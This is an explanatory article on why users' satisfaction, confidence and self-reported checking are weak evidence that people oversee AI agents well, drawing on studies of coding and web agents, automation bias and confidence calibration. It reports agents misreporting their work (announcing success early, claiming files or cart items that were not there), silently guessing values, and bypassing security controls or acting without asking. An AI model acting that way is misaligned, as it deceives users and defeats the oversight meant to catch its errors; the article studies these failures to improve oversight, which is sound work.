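# Why users' own reports are weak evidence of effective AI agent oversight

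## What a user's report would have to show

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps by itself, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a code editor. Delegation means handing a task to an agent, and it also covers each later decision to approve a step, accept the result or leave it unchecked. The user usually has to oversee the work, which means supervising the agent closely enough to recognise its failures and deal with them. Developers, employers and researchers who want to know how well users do this often ask them whether they were satisfied, how confident they are in the result and how carefully they checked it. The answers are easy to collect, but they are weak evidence that the user would have caught a serious error, partly because of how agents fail and partly because of how people notice, remember and judge their own decisions.

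### A finished task with a mistake in it

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes how a person who delegates to an agent hands over discretion as well as labour. The agent chooses which procedure to follow and may revise it halfway through. The user supplies a goal in ordinary language, a language model turns the goal into a plan, and a layer of software carries out the plan through tools, files and outside services. Errors can enter both when the model interprets the goal and when the software executes the plan.

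A small programming task from an experiment on how people oversee coding agents shows how such an error can go unnoticed (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026, *Looks Fine to Me*). The user asks the agent for a function that keeps a running total of a member's charges and treats approved, refunded and cancelled amounts differently. The agent writes the function straight into the file, and it passes all the automatic checks, which cover only basic behaviour. But the function ignores refunds when it should subtract them, so a member with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 shows a balance of $50 instead of zero.

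Nothing on the screen shows the fault. Rerunning the example that came with the task may well produce the right answer, and even a sensible extra test, such as one with a cancelled charge, does not reveal it. To find the fault, the user has to enter a charge and an equal refund and see that the balance is wrong, or read the code with refunds in mind. The user then still has to correct the function and confirm that the correction works.

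An agent's output can be right even when its method is wrong. In a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers had an agent compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's mean speed, so the final figures fell within the permitted tolerance, and the team discovered the shortcut only by going back over the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A user who looked only at the output would have had no reason to complain. With a less typical fly, the same shortcut would have produced a wrong number, and that user might still have seen no reason to complain.

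### What the overseer needs

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four requirements. The first is knowledge of what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and what its controls are for. The second is observation, which means being able to see and understand the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its output. The third is control, the power to direct the work, for instance by limiting which files the agent may touch or requiring confirmation before certain actions. The fourth is timely intervention, which means pausing, redirecting or undoing the work before a small error grows.

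Intervention depends on knowledge, observation and control. A programmer who does not know that the billing function drops refunds has no reason to press a stop button, however prominent it is. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and some into control, and neglected knowledge and observation. Passi and Singh suggest that one reason is practical, since a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. A raw log is no substitute for that account. They cite a study in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a team of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages over this one question, and the log ran to 7,230 words.

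When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", citing permission requests and the option to interrupt at any time. Passi and Singh object that a user can have these options and still lack the means to use them well. Such users risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who are blamed for failures they could not have prevented.

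Article 14 of the EU's AI Act contains a list that overlaps with these four requirements. The article, reproduced as amended on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on automated output), and disregard or reverse an output or stop the system. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring, exam marking and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. An agent that writes a billing function would not ordinarily count as high-risk.

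Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

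Article 14 concerns what the overseer is able to do, not whether they feel satisfied. But the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that a regulation can guarantee that a person can intervene, but not that they can still tell when they should.

### Perceived, behavioural and effective oversight

Much of the confusion about users' reports comes from using the word "oversight" for three different things, which Dissanayake and colleagues define separately.

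Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully users say they evaluated the agent's work. Dissanayake and colleagues measured it with two five-point questions, one about confidence that the solution met every requirement and one about how thoroughly the person had checked. Behavioural oversight is what users observably did to check the work, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements, running extra tests and questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether the checking found and resolved a real error. In the experiment, this was a yes-or-no measure of whether the participant resolved the defect.

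A programmer who runs five tests on the billing function, none of them with a refund, has done a fair amount of behavioural oversight and may sincerely report a high level of perceived oversight, even though the effective oversight is nil. Improving one kind of oversight also doesn't necessarily improve another. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface for reviewing an agent's work that helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve the accuracy of their final judgements.

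Effective oversight is hard to measure because it shows only when there is an error to find. If the agent had handled refunds correctly, a careful programmer and a careless one would have handed over the same working function. A run of trouble-free tasks therefore doesn't show whether the user would have caught a serious error, which is what an employer or a regulator usually wants to know.

Users' reports come in several forms, and they do not all describe the same thing.

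| Kind of report | Typical question | What the answer directly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How satisfied were you with the agent's work? | The user's experience of the result and of getting it |
| Confidence | How sure are you that the result is correct? | A belief about the result |
| Claimed thoroughness | How carefully did you check? | A belief about one's own checking |
| Trust | How far do you trust this agent? | An expectation about the agent in general |
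| Survey of review habits | How often do you review the agent's work before accepting it? | A memory of many past delegations |

Users' reports of their confidence, thoroughness, review habits, satisfaction and trust do not measure effective oversight. Confidence and claimed thoroughness measure perceived oversight, and a survey of review habits records what users remember doing. Satisfaction and trust are even less direct measures, since a person can be pleased with an agent, or trust it, without having checked anything.

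### Five premises

Anyone who treats a contented user as a sign of working oversight is making an inference, usually without spelling it out. The user is content with what the agent did; therefore the oversight worked. Written out in full, the step from one to the other needs at least these premises:

1. The user noticed the errors that mattered.
2. The user can tell good checking from poor checking.
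3. The user remembers the delegation accurately.
4. The user judges the decision to delegate, and not the luck that followed it.
5. The user bears the harm from any error, or at least sees it.

Premise 1 matters most, because people cannot report what they never saw. A programmer who missed the refund fault will be as content as one whose function had no fault. Users are more likely to miss faults with agents than with chatbots, because agents do more work between the request and the result. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists ways in which people and agents fail each other, including cases where an error passes through several steps unnoticed and the agent's later actions build on it.

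Even if the user did look, Premise 2 requires them to have some sense of whether they looked well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual functions). These assumptions are reasonable ways to save time, but a developer who makes the second one will run the tests, see them pass and sincerely report a thorough check. The skill of judging an agent's work may also fade with disuse. The World Economic Forum article describes a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, and raises the question of when that lawyer would lose the ability to notice a missing clause.

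Premise 3 matters more the later a user reports. A rating that the programmer gives a minute after accepting the billing function depends little on memory, while an annual survey of review habits depends on it almost entirely. By the time of the survey, the respondent has also had months to grow attached to their choice of agent.

Premise 4 concerns luck. A programmer who accepts the function without reading it, and happens to get a correct one, has made a poor decision with a good result. If the good result influences the programmer's later report, the report reflects how well the agent performed that day and is weak evidence of how well the programmer checked its work. The fruit-fly analysis would have led to a satisfied report in the same way.

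As for premise 5, the refund fault harms the member whose balance is wrong, not the programmer. The programmer may have moved to another project before anyone complains, and the complaint may go to a different department. If the programmer never learns of the harm, their rating cannot reflect it.

Each premise faces a different problem. Silent errors, which give no warning and leave the result looking finished, undermine premise 1, and misplaced confidence undermines premise 2. Choice-supportive bias, the tendency to remember an option one chose as better than it was, affects premise 3. Outcome bias, the tendency to give a decision's result too much weight when judging the decision, affects premise 4. Satisfaction metrics, which are scores built from users' ratings, depend on all five premises. They are especially vulnerable on premise 5 because the people who give the ratings are often not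 the people the errors hurt.

A false premise does not show that the oversight failed, but it means the report is no longer a reason to believe the oversight worked. The programmer with the poor memory, for example, may still have caught every fault.

### How weak is weak?

Evidence comes in degrees, and the likelihood ratio gives a way of stating them. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. For a user's report, with P standing for probability:

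likelihood ratio = P(report, if the oversight was effective) ÷ P(report, if it was not)

The odds on the claim after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 10 raises the odds tenfold. Weak evidence here means evidence with a ratio near 1, which barely changes the odds.

Suppose a hundred users each receive work from an AI agent that contains one serious error. Forty catch the error and sixty miss it. Asked afterwards, 36 of the forty say they are content with how the task went, and so do 48 of the sixty. Such a report is therefore 90 per cent probable if the oversight was effective and 80 per cent probable if it was not, a ratio of 1.125. Hearing that a user is content should raise the estimated chance that this user caught the error only from 40 per cent to about 43 per cent (36 out of 84).

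The evidence about the same 100 people could instead be a log showing that the user ran a test capable of exposing the error. If 32 of the 40 who caught the error ran such a test, and only 6 of the 60 who missed it did, the ratio is now 8. The chance that a user with such a log caught the error is 32 out of 38, or about 84 per cent.

The ratio for contentment could even fall below 1, which would make contentment slight evidence against effective oversight. A programmer who finds the refund fault learns that the agent got the job wrong and has to take time to fix it. One who misses it believes the function is finished, and so may be more likely to be content.

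We need experiments to find out whether the real ratio is above or below 1, because collecting more reports can't settle it. Estimating both probabilities in the ratio requires ground truth, a correct answer established independently of the user and the agent, to determine which work contained an error and which users caught it.

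## Errors the user never notices

Users can complain only about errors that they notice, or think they notice. The number of complaints about an AI agent therefore depends on how observant its users are as well as on how often it fails. As a share of all tasks:

complaints = e·d + (1 − e)·f

Here e is the agent's error rate, d is the chance that a user notices a given error, and f is the share of correct results that users report as faulty. Users miss errors in a share e·(1 − d) of all tasks, and these errors add nothing to the count of reported errors.

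Suppose two agents carry out 100 tasks each and nobody complains by mistake, so that f is zero.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that the user notices an error | 80% | 20% |
| Complaints | 8 | 4 |
| Unnoticed errors | 2 | 16 |

An employer who compared only complaints would choose Agent B, which makes twice as many errors as Agent A and leaves eight times as many undiscovered. Agent B draws fewer complaints whenever its users are less than half as likely as Agent A's users to notice an error. Mistaken complaints don't reverse the ranking. If users also wrongly complained about 5 per cent of correct results, Agent A would draw 12.5 complaints per 100 tasks and Agent B would draw 8.

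Nobody can infer an agent's error rate from complaints without knowing what share of its errors users notice. Four complaints per 100 tasks could mean that the agent made four errors and users noticed all of them, or that it made 40 and users noticed a tenth. If complaints halve after an update, the agent may be making half as many errors, or it may be writing more convincing summaries of its work.

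The formula also assumes that everyone who notices an error reports it, which is unlikely to be true. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents, and counted a failure only if the developer objected to it or corrected it in the chat. This excludes errors that the developer never noticed, as well as cases in which the developer quietly discarded the output or repaired the code by hand. The method is a reasonable way to study friction between people and agents, but it makes the results harder to interpret as a measure of errors. The paper found that the overall rate of such failures fell, which could mean that the agents made fewer errors or that the developers noticed or mentioned fewer of them.

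### Serious failures may be harder to notice

A single value of d hides differences between kinds of error. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures that people describe on Reddit into 23 kinds. They then had 73 experienced users of agents each read short scenarios illustrating five of these kinds and rate how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two rankings were exactly reversed and 0 that they were unrelated. Bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done all ranked as both serious and hard to notice.

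If users are less likely to notice serious errors than minor ones, their complaints will misrepresent which kinds of errors occur as well as how often. Suppose an agent makes ten minor errors, each with an 80 per cent chance of being noticed, and five serious ones, each with a 20 per cent chance. Users who report every error they notice will report about eight minor errors and one serious one. Serious errors would then make up a third of all errors but only about a ninth of complaints.

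These ratings are opinions about scenarios, though, and Mittal and colleagues did not test whether anyone caught a failure. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the correlation. Participants who had never experienced a failure but thought it plausible rated it as more serious and harder to notice than those who had experienced it. A failure that few people have experienced would therefore tend to be rated as serious and hard to notice, regardless of how serious or noticeable it actually is.

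Participants' reports of which failures they had experienced also depend on what they noticed. Thirteen of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology said that an agent had done this to them. Only five of 17 said that an agent had bypassed a security control, and one of 14 that an agent had exposed private information. Users can see flattery on the screen, but they may see no sign of a leak. Across all 23 kinds of failure, participants more often reported experiencing those they considered easier to notice. When users say they have never experienced a failure, it may be rare, or they may have been unable to see it.

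People report even less when nobody prompts them. Before seeing any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure, and their examples covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Nobody mentioned flattery. How often participants named a kind of failure had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how often they said they had experienced it after reading a scenario. The frequency of complaints on Reddit, which Mittal and colleagues estimated from 163,487 posts, had almost no correlation with those reports either (0.03). Some kinds were bound to be missing because each person gave only one example. But an open-ended feedback box also relies on unprompted recall, and most people will write about whatever comes to mind first.

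### Why users miss errors

The simplest reason users miss errors is that the work looks right. In interviews and observations with 12 users, Dissanayake and colleagues found that people accepted plausible output without checking it thoroughly and only realised this later.

Agents also misreport their own work. Tang and colleagues found such misreporting, for instance announcing success too early, in 22.58 per cent of the 16,118 failures they identified. That share grew over time even as the overall rate of failures fell. The figure counts only the false reports that developers caught. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them all. A user who relies on the agent's summary to check its work has no independent evidence, so a false summary can hide the error they are looking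 for.

The full record of the agent's steps is a better source, but nine of the 12 participants in the first study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* found its text, screenshots and plans verbose or repetitive. A shorter account is easier to read, but it might say that the agent "looked up the ticket prices" without mentioning that the agent could not find one of them and guessed.

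Two further causes are well known from research on older kinds of automation. Automation complacency is a failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Automation bias is the overreliance mentioned in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it also involves discounting information that contradicts the automated output. Suppose an agent compiles a list of museum ticket prices and gets one wrong. A complacent user answers email and never opens the museum's page. A user with automation bias opens the page, sees a different price and keeps the agent's figure anyway. More time might help the complacent user check the page, but the user with automation bias has already seen the right price and dismissed it.

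The review article *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concludes that complacency and automation bias overlap in practice, because attention is central to both. A user who only glances at the museum's page may look straight at the right price without taking it in. The review found complacency when several tasks competed for people's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. Automation bias also affected both groups, as well as teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. It led people to overlook problems the system had not flagged and to follow wrong advice.

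*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) summarises experiments in which people with several tasks were most complacent about systems that were highly and consistently reliable. When people had only the automated system to watch, its reliability made no difference to their complacency. Eye-tracking studies found that operators who missed failures had spent less time looking at the automated process on screen. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem.

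Researchers disagree about when to call someone complacent. Some infer complacency from a missed failure, but Merritt and colleagues consider this somewhat circular, since it defines the cause partly by its effect. The alternative is to compare how often a person checks with how often they ideally should. Merritt and colleagues also note that paying less attention to a reliable system can be rational. This is especially true of AI agents, since people delegate work largely to free their attention for something else. Eight of the 12 participants in the first Microsoft study wanted to leave the agent running while they did other things and return later. People therefore normally use agents under the conditions that produce complacency, and users of an agent that fails less often may notice a smaller share of its failures.

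Automation bias may matter most when an agent reports that it has finished. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, an article about doctors who use AI, notes that the bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. An agent's message that the task is complete gives a user similar reassurance. There is also evidence of automation bias with current AI systems, including in medical diagnosis, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says its size and persistence seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

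### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, by Madeleine Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, reports three studies of how well people find an agent's errors. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser, runs code and handles files, and shows the user a record of its steps with screenshots.

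In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times in a year. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent estimated the youth price after failing to find it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none arrived at the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price.

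Some participants noticed a problem and let it pass. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this rather defeated the point, and trusted it anyway. Another noticed that the agent, which was supposed to find every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, had found only five of the six, and called this "probably good enough". A third participant, who was ordering food, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed it, although the cart contained only two.

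The researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so ten wrong answers out of 12 is not an estimate of how often agents fail. The agent also ran on models that are now old, GPT-4o in the second study and GPT-5 in the third. The studies are better evidence of how often users notice errors than of how often agents make them.

For the second study, the researchers wrote summaries of finished tasks by hand in three designs. The flowchart design showed the agent's steps as a diagram. The citation design explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification design listed the requirements a correct answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could also open the agent's full record. They were then asked whether the answer was correct, and could say they had too little information to judge.

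| Design | Right judgements when the answer was wrong | Right judgements when the answer was correct | Average preference rank | Average rank for help with checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| Full record alone | not tested | not tested | 3.00 | 2.00 |

Participants did best when the agent was right and the summary gave them no reason to doubt it. When the agent was wrong, six of the 12 justified accepting an answer by saying the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can draw up a sensible plan, visit the right website and still misread a number. The flowchart drew the most attention to the overall process, and participants who used it caught the fewest wrong answers. However, the tasks differed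 between designs, which may explain some of the gap.

Participants ranked the designs from 1 (best) to 4, and of the three new designs they put the most accurate one first and the least accurate one last. Users' opinions may therefore help a developer choose between interfaces. The evidence is thin, since the top two designs were ranked almost equally and each of the four options came first for some participants and last for others. Eight participants also ranked the designs by how well they helped with checking, and they put the full record first because of its detail. But people using that record in the first study had missed most of the assumptions behind the aquarium price.

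In the third study, the researchers combined the best features of these designs into a new interface and compared it with the original record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with each, two of them correct and two wrong. They judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73 per cent) with the original record and 37 (77 per cent) with the new interface. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the new interface did not help them catch more errors. The improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers.

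Their confidence changed more than their accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was 3.64 with the original record and 4.82 with the new interface. Hedges' g measures the size of such a difference. It is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores, with a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate it. Here, dividing 1.18 points by a spread of about 1.34 gives 0.88, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For accuracy, g was 0.18.

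With so few participants, both figures are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could have made people's judgements moderately worse or much better. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, from almost no effect to a very large one. It is also based on 22 answers, some of which must have come from the same people. The study gives reason to suspect that a better-looking review screen can raise confidence without improving detection, but it does not establish how large the effect is.

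The researchers suggest that green ticks in the new interface may have reassured people, which is a plausible explanation for the rise in confidence. The interface put a tick beside each requirement that the agent's own record described as met, even if the record was wrong. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to check, and often missed an error elsewhere in the process. Nine of the 12 verified calculations, for example. With the new interface, average confidence was higher when participants missed an error (4.82) than when they caught one (4.23). The gap could be chance in a sample this small, but the results don't support treating more confident reviewers as more reliable.

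### Physicians and a failing AI

Users may notice an agent's errors more easily as a pattern than one by one. If a system that used to be right nine times out of ten starts to fail constantly, its users might be expected to say so even if they miss many of the individual errors. A randomised trial published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026 tested something close to this. The AI was a diagnostic aid rather than an agent, but the physicians similarly had to decide whether to accept its output.

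*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 per cent to about 58 per cent. Only six of them (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, 18 (37.5 per cent) said so, and the other 30 still did not report a decline.

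If the AI's advice was wrong every time in the final block, a physician could reach the right answer only by departing from it. The physicians' accuracy of around 58 per cent would then mean that they rejected the bad advice more often than not, yet few of them remarked that the AI had deteriorated. People may correct a system's errors case by case without concluding that the system is failing. If so, a lack of complaints about the AI would be poor evidence of how well the AI performed or how well the physicians handled each case.

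The direct question tripled the number of people who reported the decline, but such a question helps only if someone already suspects a problem and knows what to ask about. It may also prompt some people to agree that the system has got worse when they had not noticed anything. If the system were working properly, that answer would be a mistaken complaint.

One group of physicians had to form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, a technique psychologists call cognitive forcing. It did not improve performance in this trial, though people often propose it as a remedy for overreliance. In the final block, that group was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

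Neely notes that this was a laboratory task involving a single diagnostic skill, that 38 per cent of participants were still in training, and that the results were reported as initial evidence. The AI's decline was also far more abrupt than most failures in practice, which should have made it easier to notice.

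## Confidence and the feeling of having checked

Users who miss an error may still suspect that something is wrong, or know that they checked in a hurry. If they reported such doubts reliably, an employer could have a second person check the doubtful work. Their reliability depends on how well they judge their own checking. A questionnaire can ask how confident users are in the result, how thoroughly they feel they checked it, and how skilled they think they are more generally, for example at spotting mistakes in code. These answers can differ, since a tired expert may be confident in their skill and still know that they only skimmed today's file.

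### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be poorly calibrated, or it can discriminate poorly between right and wrong answers. The review *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry* calls confidence calibrated when its average level matches average accuracy. Confidence discriminates when people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 functions written by an AI agent, and each gets 80 judgements right. The first is 80 per cent sure of every judgement. This reviewer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, so nobody could use the ratings to find the 20 mistakes. The second is 99 per cent sure of each right judgement and 90 per cent sure of each wrong one. This reviewer is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of about 97 per cent, but has perfect discrimination. An employer who knew the pattern could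 find all 20 mistakes by rechecking the judgements rated below 95 per cent.

Discrimination is therefore the more useful property in someone who oversees an agent. An employer can adjust for a reviewer who is always overconfident by the same amount, but confidence ratings that are equally high for good and bad judgements don't help the employer tell them apart.

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) starts from a four-cell table that sorts a person's judgements by whether they were right and whether confidence was high. The likelihood ratio of a confident report is the share of right judgements made with high confidence divided by the share of wrong judgements made with high confidence. This ratio is exactly 1 for the first reviewer, who was highly confident in the same share of right and wrong judgements.

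If people rate their confidence on a longer scale, researchers can repeat the calculation with the line between "high" and "low" at each point on the scale. They combine the results into one number, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

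Fleming and Lau also point out that discrimination has a limit. People who answer entirely at random cannot tell their right guesses from their wrong ones, because they know nothing that separates the two. A programmer who has seen nothing odd about the billing function is in much the same position. A silent error gives users no reason for doubt, so they can be wrongly confident without being vain.

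### Confident about the wrong code

The billing function comes from an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which compared participants' confidence and sense of thoroughness with what they actually caught. The 36 participants were mostly intermediate Python programmers. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent error for another, and code that visibly failed the automatic checks for the third. The order varied between participants.

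Participants had to pass some checks before submitting their work, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that these covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After each task they rated their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed.

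Excluding one unusable recording, 71 tasks contained a silent error. Participants resolved 28 of these errors (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

Participants were only slightly more confident when they had resolved an error than when they had not. Their confidence averaged 4.30 for resolved errors and 4.12 for unresolved ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Even if every participant who resolved an error had given a 4 or 5, such a rating would have been only 1.26 times as likely after a success as after a failure. A rating of 4 or 5 would then raise the estimated chance that a participant had resolved the error from 39 per cent to at most 45 per cent.

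The differences between tasks were much larger, and confidence barely reflected them.

| Task | Silent error | Resolved | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Build class registers | Drops members who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report the status of gym machines | Keeps the first reading instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
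| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total members' charges | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Participants were most confident about the billing task, where they did best. But they were more confident about merging class times, where only one succeeded, than about merging tags, where half did. The table also shows that the overall figure of 39 per cent depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose to plant, so it is not an estimate of how many errors programmers catch at work, where the code is longer and the errors arise on their own. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth much effort, so people might check more carefully when a mistake would matter.

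Feedback did not make participants noticeably less confident. Their average confidence on the tasks with silent errors was 4.17 before they saw their results and 4.09 afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. But they resolved more of the errors, going from 10 of 36 in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, so any narrowing of the gap between confidence and success came from better checking. The ratings cannot be used to measure exactly how overconfident participants were, because a 4 out of 5 does not correspond to a particular success rate.

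A larger experiment found the same flat confidence when programmers only had to judge a single line. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers ten short functions each. Every function came with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that states what must be true of the function's result and raises an error if it is not. Participants correctly judged 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing.

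One function returned the items that two lists had in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it required the result to repeat an item if the first list contained it twice. Only 10 per cent of the participants who saw this assertion noticed the mistake, while 92 per cent of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

Participants' average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether the assertion was right or wrong and whether they had judged it well or badly. Their verdicts were also weak evidence of whether an assertion was correct. They accepted 74 per cent of correct assertions and 51 per cent of incorrect ones, so a correct assertion was only about 1.45 times as likely to be accepted as an incorrect one.

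Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, but comments did not improve accuracy overall. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions raised average confidence to 4.25, compared with 3.99 without a comment, and people judged less accurately with them than with comments that described the assertion exactly. An agent's summary of its own work can also leave out conditions. The new review screen in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* likewise raised confidence without meaningfully improving accuracy.

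The assertions in this experiment came from an old model, GPT-3.5, and covered single functions. Kaufman and colleagues argue that this matters little because they were testing human understanding, though newer models may make different kinds of mistakes. They designed the experiment to study comments, and decided to compare correct with incorrect assertions only after noticing how large the gap was.

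### A weak signal, with and without AI

Confidence is sometimes more informative than this. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 people to answer 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test with help from ChatGPT. Participants had to consult it at least once per question and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average rating was 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.62, which means that a randomly chosen right answer would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong answer from the same participant about 62 per cent of the time. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

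Participants thought they had answered about 17 of the 20 questions correctly, but their average score was 13. Nearly six in ten described relying heavily on the AI, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the reply.

The second experiment in the paper does not support the conclusion that AI makes people worse judges of their own work. It split 452 people into a group with ChatGPT and a group without, and everyone could earn a bonus for estimating their own score accurately.

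| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Average estimate of own score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Confidence in right answers (0–100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the second experiment, people with and without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by almost the same amount, and their confidence was about equally poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The first experiment had suggested a larger bias with AI, but its comparison group came from an earlier study by other researchers. In the second experiment, the people with ChatGPT were more confident overall. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as people without it were in their right ones, or slightly more. A manager who rechecked only the answers with confidence ratings below 80 would therefore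 miss more of the errors if staff started using AI, even though the staff had become no worse at judging themselves.

The participants worked on exam questions with a chatbot and could see the whole problem on the screen. People overseeing an agent usually have to judge work they didn't see happen, so they have less to base their confidence on.

Among 1,667 people who tried to tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, those who rated their own detection ability more highly did tend to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.38, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). This correlation compares people with one another, so it does not show that a given person felt less sure about the portraits they got wrong. Confidence may also be a better guide to accuracy in this task than in programming, because everything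 the viewer needs is in the picture, while a programmer has to think of the test that would expose the error.

### How far the checking got

Most participants in the coding experiment failed to think of that test. To work out how far each of the 71 attempts had progressed, Dissanayake and colleagues reviewed participants' messages to the agent, the examples they ran and their changes to the code.

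| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Total (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required test | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Resolved it after these steps | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Resolved it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

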